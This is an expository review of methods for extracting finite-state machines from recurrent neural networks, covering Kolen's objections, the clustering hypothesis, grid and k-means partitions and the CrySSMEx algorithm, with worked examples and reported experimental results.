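Kolen had already argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that extraction can produce finite-state descriptions of networks that have no finite-state behaviour. He started from the same definition of equivalent states as this section, and objected that methods grouping hidden states by position ignore it.

Kolen's example is a network with three units that updates itself without any changing input. It outputs A if its first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. After one step, the points were still close together, but the ball had stretched in one direction. At step 7, they lay on both sides of the output boundary for the first time. By step 17, they were spreading along a two-dimensional sheet, and by step 50 they covered the whole attractor. The largest distance between any two points grew exponentially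 until the size of the attractor limited it. Such sensitivity to initial conditions is a standard mark of chaos.

One of Kolen's simpler examples helps show why smaller regions don't solve the problem. The state is a single number x between 0 and 1. Each step doubles x and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. The output is A, B or C, depending on which third of the range x falls in.

| Region | Values of x | Values after one step | Possible next outputs |
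|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 2/3 | A or B |
| B | 1/3 to 2/3 | 2/3 to 1, or 0 to 1/3 | C or A |
| C | 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 | B or C |

All three regions meet the output condition but fail the transition condition. The rule is deterministic, but it looks random when we track only the regions. Small gaps between states double at each step, so making the regions 10,000 times narrower only delays the failure by about 13 steps. Any two different values of x eventually give different outputs, so no two states are equivalent and no finite partition can meet both conditions.

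Kolen's conclusion is right for his own network. A small ball of states spreads to cover the whole attractor, which the output boundary divides, so the states in the ball eventually give different outputs. But spreading alone doesn't prevent many states from being treated as one. Suppose we add a third unit to the p and q network that follows the doubling rule without affecting p, q or the output. Two states with the same p and q soon move far apart in the third unit, yet they give the same output for every string. The four regions defined by p and q still meet both conditions. A method that grouped states by distance might divide them along the third unit and find nondeterminism, but only because it put the boundaries in the wrong place.

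### Do noise, rounding or short inputs answer the objection?

Casey's theorem rules out the kind of behaviour Kolen described in any network that answers correctly despite noise up to some fixed size. For example, if a network still answers correctly with noise of up to 0.01, a difference of 0.01 between two hidden states can't reverse its later answers. Kolen's network isn't robust in this way, so the two results don't contradict each other. We need evidence about a particular network to know which result applies to it.

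Many trained networks seem to lie between the two. Carrasco and colleagues report that hidden states form clear clusters on strings about as long as those used in training. On longer strings, they found that the clusters blur and finally merge, and the output becomes wrong.

Researchers can also train a network to be more robust. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added a little noise to the activation function during training. The noise made the units saturate, meaning that they moved to the flat ends of the squashing function, where a small change in the input hardly changes the output. The hidden states then formed clusters with deterministic, stable transitions between them. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, built clustering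 into the network, so that discrete states develop as it learns.

Kolen discusses Das and Mozer's approach and an earlier one by Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, who replaced the continuous update with a step function. He doubts that the clusters in a step-function network are a discovery, since the function can only put the state at the corners of the state space. He also notes that good algorithms for learning finite automata already exist. The wider problem with using these networks as a reply is that they show how to build a network that suits extraction, but we learn less from them about how to understand a network trained without such help.

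A digital computer stores each unit's value in a fixed number of bits, so every network it runs is strictly a finite-state machine. But that machine can be too large to help explain the network. Three units with 32 bits each have 2⁹⁶ possible states, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Kolen anticipates this difficulty, saying it is probably intractable to distinguish a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many. Blair and Pollack's procedure has to stop on any finite grid because the number of possible states is finite, so they compared two grids instead of relying on one.

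If only strings up to a certain length matter, the states in a region need to stay together only that long. For strings of up to 15 symbols from a two-letter alphabet, a finite machine always exists, because we can give each of the 65,535 strings its own state, but it is useful only if it has far fewer states than that. A small machine works for strings of every length if the network is robust, but in a chaotic network the number of regions needed rises steeply with length. For example, predicting 15 outputs of the doubling system in advance takes 49,152 regions, and each further output doubles that number.

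A small machine can therefore be justified for strings up to a certain length if the network's regions become less distinct only slowly as strings get longer, and if the machine's users know the limit. A machine that matches the network on short strings may not match it on longer ones.

### Kolen's objection from the choice of observation

Kolen's other objection applies even without chaos. A point moves around a circle at constant speed. At regular intervals, an observer writes r if the point is in the right half of the circle and l if it is in the left half.

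Suppose the point advances 80 degrees between samples, starts at 0 degrees, and counts as right from 0 up to 180 degrees. The observer writes rrr ll rr ll and then repeats it. Kolen calls each run of r's followed by a run of l's a sentence. At any fixed speed, there are at most three different sentences, and the numbers of r's and l's in each differ by at most one.

He then pools the sentences from many points that move at different speeds, just as a natural language comes from many speakers. Slower points produce longer runs, with no upper limit. The pooled language contains n r's followed by n l's for every n above zero, along with the sentences in which one run is longer by one. No DFA can recognise it, because the machine would have to store the number of r's in a run of any length. The language is context-free, the next class up in the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the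 power of the device needed to recognise them. A context-free language needs a device with a stack for memory.

We can instead divide the circle into three equal parts, r, c and l. The point in the example then produces rr c ll r cc l. Together, the sentences from all speeds form a language with runs of r's, c's and l's whose lengths differ by at most one. This language is context-sensitive and not context-free, so even an automaton with a stack cannot recognize it, although the points move exactly as before. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias makes a dynamical system equivalent to a finite automaton.

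The example does show that a machine describes a system as observed in a particular way. The same is true of DFAs, since the running example needs only two states if we ignore the count of 0s. However, the researcher has little freedom in choosing how to observe an acceptor, because the task fixes the input symbols and the network's own output rule determines whether a string is accepted. If the language is regular, this leaves a single minimal DFA.

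Researchers have more choice about which states to merge when the network outputs real numbers, such as probabilities for the next letter. They have to decide how large a difference in output makes two states distinct, and different thresholds can produce different machines from the same network. They should report the threshold and check how much the machine changes when they vary it.

The jump in complexity also depends on pooling sentences from many points. One point at one speed has at most three sentences, and any finite set of sentences is a regular language. The context-free language describes an unlimited population of points, whereas a trained network has one set of weights. Limiting the length of runs also makes the language regular. If no run can be longer than about 100 symbols, a DFA with roughly 200 states recognises the two-region language. Noise is another reason to doubt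 that runs can be unlimited, since Casey's corollary allows only finitely many distinguishable states. Still, a list of 200 states can be a poor way to describe a counter, and the case for a continuous explanation is strongest for networks that count.

### When only the machine matters

Kolen accepts that his objections may not matter to an engineer who trains a network only to find a finite-state machine. The engineer can discard the network afterwards, and how it worked makes no difference to the result. Kolen compares this with interior-point methods in linear programming, which move through the inside of the set of allowed solutions to reach a corner. Training similarly moves through continuous networks to reach a discrete machine.

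The extracted machine can even be more accurate than the network. Tiňo and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes extract the correct machine from a network that fails on long strings. Regions that work properly at first may degrade only after many repetitions of a symbol, so short strings are enough to reveal the right transitions. The machine applies these transitions without drift, so it is perfectly accurate on long strings but a poor match for the network's behavior on them.

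In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) use a recurrent network to build a transducer, a finite-state machine that rewrites one string as another, for example "run" as "runs". They train a simple recurrent network to do the rewriting, with a penalty that discourages its weight matrices from stretching the differences between vectors. They then group the hidden states into clusters. They split a cluster if the same symbol often leads from it to different clusters, and delete conflicting transitions that are rare.

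Deleting transitions makes the machine deterministic, but it doesn't make the network meet the transition condition. This is acceptable for Ginn and colleagues because they judge the transducer by its accuracy on words it has not seen. In Cebuano it inflected 86.5% of the test words correctly, the same share as a transducer written by a human expert. In Tagalog it inflected 38.3% correctly, against 77.8% for the expert's. Neither figure measures how often the transducer agrees with the network, so even the Cebuano result doesn't show what the network remembers. Anyone who wants to know that can't rely on Kolen's concession and has to check the deleted transitions as well as the remaining ones.

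## Do the hidden states of trained networks form meaningful clusters?

Most extraction methods group nearby vectors into regions, although a region can have any shape as long as it meets the two conditions on a partition. These methods assume that the hidden states a trained network visits form clusters, and that the states in one cluster have the same meaning for the task. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023) calls this assumption the clustering hypothesis.

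Earlier evidence for the hypothesis came from a few small networks. In *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN* (2018), for example, Hou and Zhou saw clusters in the ten-dimensional hidden states of four kinds of network, including LSTMs and GRUs. Muškardin and colleagues object that this work covered only two regular languages and one language-processing task with two clusters.

### A test on 1,350 networks

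Muškardin and colleagues used 59 regular languages, so they knew the correct machine for each one. Five came from earlier research, including the third, fifth and seventh Tomita languages, and a random generator produced the other 54. No machine had more than 12 states. For each language they trained 24 networks, two for each combination of three sizes and four types. The types were LSTM, GRU and two simple recurrent networks, one with tanh units and one with ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Of the 1,416 networks, they kept the 1,350 that correctly classified at least 80% of a further sample of strings.

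They then ran each network and the correct minimal DFA together on 2,000 strings. This gave about 10,000 different hidden states per network, each labeled with the DFA's state at that moment. The clustering programs received only the hidden states, and the researchers used the labels afterwards to score the clusters.

Their score, called ambiguity, is based on entropy. If a share p(q) of the hidden states in a cluster belongs to DFA state q, and the DFA has |Q| states, then

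ambiguity = −Σ p(q) log p(q), with logarithms to base |Q|

The result is 0 if the whole cluster belongs to one DFA state and 1 if it is spread equally over all of them. In the running example, a cluster of four hidden states, three of which belong to A and one to B, has an ambiguity of 0.75 × 0.21 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.41. To score a whole network, the researchers average the ambiguity of its clusters, weighted by size. If the only other cluster holds 12 hidden states that all belong to C, the weighted ambiguity is 4/16 × 0.41, or about 0.10. They call a clustering perfect if its weighted ambiguity is zero.

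Before any clustering, the researchers gave the labels to two standard linear classifiers, which divide the state space with flat boundaries. Linear discriminant analysis classified every hidden state correctly in 74% of the networks, and logistic regression did so in 91%. The classifiers were fitted and scored on the same hidden states, so these figures don't show how well the boundaries would work on new strings. Still, flat boundaries could almost never separate 10,000 randomly labelled points in a space of at most a few hundred dimensions.

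Clustering without the labels was harder. The table gives results for three of the methods, where n is the number of states in the correct DFA. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, and the user chooses k. DBSCAN joins points that have enough close neighbours. Mean shift moves centres towards the densest nearby region, and its bandwidth sets the size of the neighbourhood used.

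| Method | Clusters (average) | Perfect clusterings | Mean weighted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, k = n | 8 | 4% | 0.395 |
| k-means, k = 2n | 16 | 15% | 0.200 |
| k-means, k = 4n | 33 | 32% | 0.068 |
| k-means, k = 8n | 67 | 58% | 0.018 |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.5 | 99 | 47% | 0.050 |
| Mean shift, 1/4 of the default bandwidth | 136 | 96% | 0.011 |
| Mean shift, 1/8 of the default bandwidth | 391 | 99% | 0.005 |

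K-means with k = 8n is probably the most useful setting, because it keeps the number of clusters manageable. Its ambiguity is low on average but reached 0.67 in the worst network. Someone with an unfamiliar network wouldn't know n, and without a correct DFA to check against, they couldn't tell whether their network was one of the bad cases. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that clustering alone is not dependable enough for safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving.

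### Why mean shift scores so well

Mean shift did better than logistic regression, even though logistic regression had the labels, but this advantage is partly an artifact of how small its clusters were. Because mean shift is slow, the researchers gave it only a quarter of the hidden states, about 2,500 per network. With the smallest bandwidth, it divided these into 391 clusters on average, or about six hidden states per cluster. The most it produced for any network was 1,448 clusters, which averages fewer than two hidden states per cluster.

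A cluster with a single member always has an ambiguity of zero, so a method that gave every vector its own cluster would get a perfect score without grouping anything. Muškardin and colleagues acknowledge that the large number of clusters weakens their result. The k-means figure is more reliable because it comes from 67 clusters for 10,000 hidden states, or about 150 states per cluster on average.

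Mean shift can also succeed with few clusters. In a second experiment, the researchers calculated weights that make a simple recurrent network reproduce a given DFA, added noise to the weights and trained the network until its accuracy was 100%. On 95 such networks, mean shift with a quarter of the default bandwidth found 25 clusters on average, and 93 of the clusterings were perfect. But these networks started close to a solution with dense clusters, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary training produces such a solution.

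### Several clusters for one state

K-means with k = n was perfect for only 4% of the networks, although flat boundaries could separate the DFA states in 91%. The main reason seems to be that a network often stores the same DFA state in several places. The latest symbol directly affects the new hidden state, so two strings that reach the same DFA state through different symbols can produce quite different vectors.

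The networks with calculated weights have one cluster for each transition of the DFA. In the running example, the DFA can enter state A from B by reading a 0 or from C by reading a 1, so A has two clusters. The four states have eight clusters in total.

These copies do little harm, because they are equivalent states, which minimisation merges. Muškardin and colleagues built machines from perfect clusterings and found that minimising them gave the correct DFA. Oliva and Lago-Fernández got the same result with a 20-unit network trained with noise on the third Tomita language. Only four units were active, and their values formed eight clusters, which minimisation reduced to the correct five states.

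Having too few clusters is worse than having too many, because minimisation cannot separate non-equivalent hidden states that are in the same cluster. Marzouk therefore recommends, as a general rule, running k-means with many clusters and minimising afterwards.

The number of clusters can also overstate how much a network remembers. Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained another network to add two numbers in base 4, one pair of digits at a time. Its hidden states formed 14 clusters, but only one unit sent its value back into the recurrent layer. That unit presumably stored the carry, the only information the network needs to keep from one pair of digits to the next. Many of the differences between clusters concerned only the current output.

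### Which networks cluster well?

GRU networks gave the clearest clusters. For 88% of the GRU networks, both linear classifiers were perfect and the ambiguity of k-means with k = 8n never exceeded 0.034. ReLU networks had the highest ambiguity on average. Muškardin and colleagues suggest this is because tanh units form clusters at the flat ends of their range, whereas ReLU values have no upper limit.

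Ambiguity also fell as accuracy rose during training, with rank correlations of −0.87 for simple recurrent networks, −0.96 for LSTMs and −0.90 for GRUs. These correlations are weaker evidence of a link than they appear, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated. Part of the link also comes from how ambiguity is scored, since the labels are taken from the correct DFA and not from the network's own behaviour. If a network wrongly treats two DFA states as the same, a cluster that contains both describes the network accurately but still counts as ambiguous.

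A bigger limitation is the size of the networks. Muškardin and colleagues set the width of each layer to the number of transitions in the DFA, or to one and a half times that number. For the fifth Tomita language, this means 8 or 12 units. No DFA had more than 72 transitions, so no layer had more than 108 units. The researchers left out very large networks because they would have had to reduce the number of dimensions before clustering, which would have made the methods harder to compare. This was sensible for their purposes, but the study therefore provides little evidence about networks with many hundreds of units, where reading the hidden state is hardest.

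Marzouk went slightly further and applied k-means to networks of 50, 100 and 150 units. The extracted machines also worked on strings outside the set used to build them, which he takes as support for the hypothesis. But he used only Tomita's languages, whose automata have at most five states.

Muskardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, added context-free languages to the comparison and found that clustering became substantially less accurate, even without larger networks. They conclude that clustering is not a reliable way to simplify networks for tasks like natural language processing. This is expected, because no finite set of clusters is enough for a context-free language that is not regular.

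### Decoding the states with the answers supplied

Michalenko and colleagues had studied a related question on about 500 random regular languages, whose minimal DFAs had up to 14 states. They trained decoders, functions that predict the DFA state from the hidden state. Accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the DFA grew. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones, so the shape of the boundaries between states was not limiting accuracy.

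The researchers then let the decoder treat some DFA states as one. Their procedure tries every pair of states, merges the pair that gives the highest decoding accuracy, and repeats until two groups remain. Accuracy rises automatically when there are fewer labels, so they compared their merges with random ones. Their procedure reached 90% accuracy with fewer merges than random merging did.

Many of the merges made sense. For a language of simple e-mail addresses, the procedure first merged two states that both match a run of letters from a to d but occur at different places in the address. For a language of dates, it tended to merge states at the same position in the string.

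They also tested the transitions by decoding a hidden state, applying the DFA's transition to the result, and checking whether this gave the same group as decoding the network's next hidden state. After a few merges, the two groups usually matched. This test is a version of the transition condition from the previous section, checked only on recorded states.

The merges may mean that the network has not learned to distinguish the merged states, or that it stores the distinction in a way that the decoder misses. A network that cannot distinguish two states of a minimal DFA must get some strings wrong. Michalenko and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, since even an oversized nonlinear decoder never fitted its training data perfectly. They trained each network on only 1,000 strings, whereas Muškardin and colleagues used 50,000 and continued until the network was perfect on the validation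 strings for three passes in a row. This difference in training may explain why the states were so much easier to separate in the later study.

### Clusters before training

Finding clusters in a trained network doesn't show that training produced them. Kolen, whose objections to extraction appear in the previous section, argued this in a second paper, *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (1994). He used the same grammar as Cleeremans and colleagues but did not train a network on it. He gave random weights to a two-unit network and ran it on every grammatical string of up to eight letters.

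The hidden states formed clusters that matched the nodes of the grammar. The network had grouped the strings by their last two letters, which always determine the node in this grammar. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had already published a diagram of an untrained network whose hidden states clustered by the latest letter.

A network with one unit is enough to show how this happens. Suppose its value h starts anywhere between 0 and 1. Reading a 0 replaces h with h/4, and reading a 1 replaces it with h/4 + 3/4. Each symbol shrinks the range of possible values to a quarter of its length, with a 0 moving the range toward 0 and a 1 moving it toward 1.

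| Last two symbols | Possible values of h |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0 to 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.19 to 0.25 |
| 01 | 0.75 to 0.81 |
| 11 | 0.94 to 1 |

The hidden states form four compact clusters, although the network has learned nothing. If the task is to accept strings that end in 01, each cluster corresponds to a single DFA state, because the last two symbols determine that state. The clusters don't help with the running example. Its DFA also has four states, but a string that ends in 00 can lead to any of them. With strings of various lengths, each cluster would have an ambiguity close to 1.

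Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this result. Suppose that reading any symbol multiplies the distance between two hidden states by at most C, where C is less than 1. In a network with N units that take values between 0 and 1, two strings with the same last L symbols then lead to hidden states no further apart than

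C^L × √N

With 16 units and C = 0.5, the two states are within 0.125 of each other after five shared symbols, in a space whose longest diagonal is 4. Researchers usually start training with small weights, which make the updates shrink distances like this. Clustering the hidden states of an untrained network therefore gives something close to a Markov model, which predicts the next symbol from the most recent ones. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that these models are easy to extract before any training.

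Kolen concludes that the clustering of hidden states, the most cited discovery about training recurrent networks, does not depend on training. On his account, the network seems to adjust its output rule to suit clusters that already exist. This is convincing for the grammar he tested, but it can't be true of every task. In the running example, if two strings lead to different DFA states, they will still do so after the same continuation is added to both, however long it is. An accurate network has to keep their hidden states apart throughout, whereas an update that shrinks all distances would bring them together. To solve this task for strings of any length, training has to change how the network updates its hidden state.

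Muškardin and colleagues obtained a perfect k-means clustering with 16 clusters from a network trained on the fifth Tomita language. This is one of their more persuasive results because grouping by recent symbols could not have produced it.

### Showing that a cluster was learned

Tiňo and colleagues recommend always comparing a trained network with models extracted from it before training. For clusters, this means running the same strings through the untrained network, clustering its hidden states with the same method and number of clusters, and comparing the ambiguity scores. Only the improvement over the untrained network is evidence of learning. Several random starting points would be better than one.

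Trained and untrained networks have to be compared using the same number of clusters, because more clusters also help an untrained network. With k = 8n, a four-state DFA gets 32 clusters. If the alphabet has two letters, that is enough to give every combination of the last five symbols its own cluster.

The training curves from Muškardin and colleagues nearly provide this control, since they show ambiguity falling from its initial level. But the 58% success rate covers only trained networks, so we can't tell how much of it an untrained network would have achieved. It could be a substantial share, because 54 of the 59 machines were random. A random DFA often has short strings that lead to the same state from any starting state, and after it reads one, its later states depend only on the symbols that follow.

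Researchers can also compare strings that have the same ending but lead to different DFA states. In the running example, 0110 leads to A and 10110 leads to C, although both end in 0110. If the hidden states for such pairs reliably fall in different clusters, they must depend on what came before the shared ending.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández provide strong evidence of this kind. One of their languages contains the strings that start with b and end with a, so the network has to remember the first symbol throughout. They trained 20 networks on strings of at most 100 symbols, and accuracy stayed at 100% on strings of a million symbols. A network that shrinks all distances between hidden states could not have done this, because long strings that differ only in their first symbol would end in nearly the same state.

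They also added noise to the hidden states of a network trained on the third Tomita language, and the states returned to the centres of the expected clusters within a few steps. This shows that the clusters are stable, but it is weaker evidence of learning, because an untrained network that shrinks the distances between states also recovers from noise.

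## How is a machine extracted by dividing up the state space?

The oldest way to extract a machine is to choose a partition of the state space first and then see how the network moves between its regions. In the survey *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Henrik Jacobsson describes a recipe that most methods of this kind share:

1. Divide the state space into a finite number of regions.
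2. Feed inputs to the network and record which regions it visits and what it outputs there.
3. Build a machine from the recorded moves between regions.
4. Minimise the machine.

The methods differ mainly in the first two steps, which is also where most of the errors arise.

### The recipe worked by hand

The tanh network from the discussion of Casey's theorem is small enough that we can extract a machine from it on paper. The network has two units, with values p and q. Each input symbol changes these to tanh(2p) and tanh(2q), and a 0 also flips the sign of p, while a 1 flips the sign of q. The network accepts if p + q is greater than 1. We start it at p = q = 0.65.

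In the first step, we cut the range of each unit at zero, which gives four regions named by the signs of p and q. In the second step, we start from the initial hidden state and try both symbols. Whenever the network enters a new region, we keep the hidden state it arrived with as that region's representative, and later try both symbols from there. If the region is not new, we record the transition and do not explore further from that hidden state.

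| Region | Representative | Output | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + | (0.65, 0.65) | accept | (−0.86, 0.86), in − + | (0.86, −0.86), in + − |
| − + | (−0.86, 0.86) | reject | (0.94, 0.94), in + + | (−0.94, −0.94), in − − |
| + − | (0.86, −0.86) | reject | (−0.94, −0.94), in − − | (0.94, 0.94), in + + |
| − − | (−0.94, −0.94) | reject | (0.95, −0.95), in + − | (−0.95, 0.95), in − + |

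The search ends after eight steps of the network because every region found has a transition for both symbols. Renaming the regions A, B, C and D in the order of the table gives exactly the DFA of the running example, so minimisation merges no states.

Omlin and Giles published this grid method in 1996, building on earlier work by Giles and colleagues. In general, it divides the range of each unit into the same number of equal intervals, and a region is a combination of one interval from each unit. The search is breadth-first, so it tries all shorter strings before longer ones.

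The search tests only one hidden state per region. When the network returned to the first region at (0.94, 0.94), we assumed that it would behave as it had from (0.65, 0.65). This assumption was safe because the four regions meet both conditions on a partition, but the search doesn't check that they do.

### Regions that are too coarse or too fine

Suppose we divide the state space by the sign of p and ignore q. The search starts in the region where p is positive, in a state the network accepts. Reading a 1 leads to (0.86, −0.86), which the network rejects. But p is still positive there, so the search records a loop and moves on. Reading a 0 leads to the other region, and a second 0 leads back.

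The result is a two-state machine that accepts every string with an even number of 0s and ignores the 1s. It is deterministic, complete and minimal, and has no visible sign of a mistake. It even agrees with the network on about three quarters of random strings of mixed lengths.

We could have noticed the problem by recording all the hidden states on a set of strings instead of one per region, because the region where p is positive would then contain both accepting and rejecting states. Jacobsson calls this approach sampling and the earlier one searching. A completed search always yields a full deterministic machine, but it hides conflicts and may explore inputs that never occur in practice. Sampling covers only what the chosen strings contain, so the record may include conflicting transitions or lack some. In 1998, Schellhammer and colleagues kept the most frequent of any conflicting transitions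 and sent missing ones to a "rescue state".

Regions that are too fine do less harm, at least in this network. If we cut each unit's range into 20 intervals of width 0.1, the grid has 400 cells, but the search visits only seven. The starting values of 0.65 and the first values of 0.86 fall into intervals of their own, while all later values lie between 0.9 and 1. The extra states are duplicates of A, B and C, so minimisation reduces the seven states to four.

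The number of visited cells stays small because the network pulls its hidden state towards four points. Without such attraction, dividing the space more finely keeps producing new regions, as it did for some of Blair and Pollack's networks.

According to Jacobsson, researchers usually choose the number of intervals by starting with two and adding more until the machine classifies all the training strings correctly. This is a reasonable way to recover the language but a poor way to understand the network, because it tests the machine's accuracy on the training strings and not its fidelity to the network. If the network misclassifies some of those strings, the procedure will reject any machine that reproduces the errors.

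### The grid on larger networks

Omlin and Giles demonstrated their method on networks with 8 units. Dividing each unit's range into two intervals gives 256 cells, which a computer can search easily. But each additional unit doubles the number of cells, and the grid can't be made any coarser without leaving some units undivided.

Weiss and colleagues tried the grid on the networks from their own experiments, the smallest of which had 50 units per layer. Many had learned random languages over a three-letter alphabet, each with a minimal DFA of ten states. They used two intervals per unit and allowed 1,000 seconds for each extraction.

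The search did not finish in that time. The incomplete machines often had more than 60,000 states, and the share of 1,000-symbol strings that they could process fell towards zero. A search that stops early leaves regions with no outgoing transitions, and a long string soon reaches one. With three letters there are 59,049 strings of exactly ten symbols, plus all the shorter ones. If hardly any two strings share a region, a search that has found 60,000 states has therefore not yet covered every string of up to ten symbols.

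On the strings they could process, the machines agreed with the network very often, in many cases more than 99% of the time. Weiss and colleagues offer two explanations. The grid may be fine enough to capture the network's behaviour, given enough time. Or it may have so many cells (they put the number at 2⁵⁰ for the smallest networks) that nearly every hidden state got its own, which would make the machine only a list of the strings already tried. The second explanation seems more likely for machines this large. The same effect gave mean shift its good scores when its clusters had few members.

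The problem with the grid is that it cuts every unit, even those that don't matter. In our two-unit network, both cuts were useful. If we added 48 units that only recorded recent symbols, the grid would cut those too, splitting each of the four useful regions into a separate piece for every recent history it could distinguish.

### Clusters instead of a grid

K-means avoids this growth because the user sets the number of regions, k, regardless of how many units the network has. In 1993, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth used k-means to cluster the recorded hidden states, then ran the same kind of search as before, with the centre of each cluster as its representative. Because a centre is an average, it may be a state that the network never visits.

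In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang and colleagues instead took the transitions from recorded runs and kept the most frequent one for each cluster and symbol. They used second-order networks, in which each symbol effectively has its own weight matrix. For each of the seven Tomita languages, they trained ten networks from random initial hidden states on strings of 3 to 15 symbols. They then extracted a machine from each network for every k from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per language.

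An extraction counted as a success only if the machine classified every test string correctly. The success rate was 100% for the first language, 50% for the third and 75% on average.

Many of the failures follow from the choice of k. No training string was shorter than three symbols, so the machines contained extra states that enforced this minimum length. For the third language, the result had six states instead of five, so the three smallest values of k could not have worked. Those values account for 23% of the extractions, less than half of the failures. The rest must have other causes, such as clusters that mixed several states. Accuracy was generally poor until k reached about 8.

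More units helped in these experiments. On the third language, networks with more than 20 units gave the correct machine for most values of k, while small ones did so only for a few. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that larger networks separate their states better. The result is encouraging, but these networks were still far smaller than those on which the grid failed.

### A correct machine can be a poor description

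The success rates measure accuracy, which can differ greatly from fidelity, as one case in the study shows. A network was trained on the fourth language, which forbids three 0s in a row. After 40 passes through the training data, it classified all the short test strings correctly, and extraction gave the correct machine. On strings of 200 symbols, the machine was still always right, but the network was right less than 1% of the time, so the two agreed on less than 1% of these strings. (The study labels these figures as errors but discusses them as accuracies.) Almost every random string of that length contains three 0s in a row, so the network must have wrongly accepted nearly all of them.

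The machine is an almost exactly wrong description of how the network behaves on long inputs, even though it came from the network's hidden states.

On the fifth language, our running example, the network had learned little by 750 passes. Up to then it classified between 29% and 63% of the short test strings correctly, and the extracted machines were right on 67%. At 800 passes both reached 100%. Wang and colleagues suggest that training had been stuck in a poor solution and that the right partition appeared only when it escaped. Extracting a machine before the network had learned the task did not reveal the answer here, although it did for the third language.

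### Does the type of network matter?

The same approach has worked less well on other kinds of network. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* applied one extraction method to five types and found that second-order networks gave the best and most stable results, while success with the others depended heavily on the language. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) reports that on the fifth and sixth languages, extraction gave correct machines only for second-order networks and multiplicative integration networks, which also multiply the contributions of the input and the previous state. Extraction failed for simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs.

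Two other results indicate that at least some GRU networks do store these languages as discrete states. Muškardin and colleagues found that GRU networks formed the clearest clusters of the four network types they tested. Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven languages from GRU networks with 100 units per layer, using a method that does not fix the partition in advance. So either the earlier GRU networks had learned the languages less well, or the clustering put boundaries in the wrong places.

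Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 50 units, to recognise balanced parentheses mixed with the 26 letters of the alphabet. The language is not regular, but a DFA that tracks nesting up to a fixed depth can approximate it. The training strings nested up to 11 deep, which such a DFA can track with only 13 states, one for each depth from 0 to 11 and a dead state. They extracted DFAs by clustering the networks' hidden states with k-means, trying various values of k up to 100. The best of these DFAs approximated the language only up to depth 3, and even within that depth they accepted some unbalanced strings.

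K-means had several times as many clusters as it needed but still missed a necessary distinction in nesting depth, probably because it places centres to minimise their distances to the recorded states. With 28 symbols, much of that distance may reflect the latest symbol, which is a poor guide to depth, and if deeply nested positions are uncommon in the data, they have little effect on the centres. On another network, trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses, k-means produced a machine that rejected every string, although half the strings used to build it were valid addresses.

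Weiss and colleagues point out that the grid and k-means methods both fix the partition before extraction begins and cannot detect when a region is too coarse. So users have to run them with several settings and pick the machine that looks best.

### CrySSMEx

An algorithm that Jacobsson and Ziemke presented in 2005 uses the conflicts themselves to decide where to cut. Its full name is the Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor, or CrySSMEx. It works from a fixed record of the network's runs and starts with a single region that covers the whole state space. Then it repeats these steps:

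- Build a machine from the record, with a probability on each transition that reflects how often it occurred.
- Look for ambiguous regions, in which the recorded states have different outputs or the same symbol leads to different regions.
- Split each ambiguous region. If the outputs differ, group its hidden states by output. If they agree, take the symbol with the least predictable result and group the states by the region it leads to.
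- Merge regions that the record gives no reason to keep apart.

The algorithm stops when every transition has a probability of 0 or 1.

In the running example, the first split is by output and separates A from B, C and D. Reading a 0 then leads from B to A but from C and D back into the region they share with B, so the second split separates B. Reading a 1 leads from C to A and from D to B, so the third split separates C from D. No ambiguity remains, and the machine has four states.

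Blair and Pollack's procedure makes cuts for the same reason, but on a grid of points that covers the whole state space. CrySSMEx uses only recorded states, so it can handle many more units. It also ignores differences between hidden states that affect neither the output nor the next region, so our 48 extra units would not cause any splits. But it enforces the transition condition only on the record, so an unrecorded string may still break it.

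In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied a version of the algorithm to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in a small artificial version of English. The record held 1,400 steps from 200 sentences of the form "boys that see girl like woman", each with an end marker. They used the class of the predicted word, such as noun or singular verb, as the machine's output.

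The first split gave a machine with five states. After any noun, it usually went to a state that predicted "that". When "that" arrived, it moved to a state predicting a singular verb with 75% probability, or to one predicting a plural verb with 25% probability. The transition was ambiguous because the machine had not kept the number of the noun. The next round therefore split the region, giving a machine with seven states, including different ones for singular and plural nouns at the start of a sentence. The algorithm was not given grammatical number, but found the distinction because the network's later predictions depended on it.

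Removing every ambiguity took 38 rounds, and Jacobsson and colleagues say that the later machines became very difficult to read. Many of their states were based on little data, because the algorithm treats a transition the same whether it occurred once or a hundred times. Even the seven-state machine had a transition that existed only because of where the record stopped. A user can end the process early and accept a machine that still has probabilities on some transitions, which makes the description shorter but less faithful.

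Missing transitions also make merging unreliable. If a region has no recorded transition for some symbol, it may look equivalent to two regions that differ from each other. Jacobsson and colleagues merged all three in this case. They admit that a region with no outgoing transitions would match every other region and collapse the machine into a single state, though this did not happen in their experiment.

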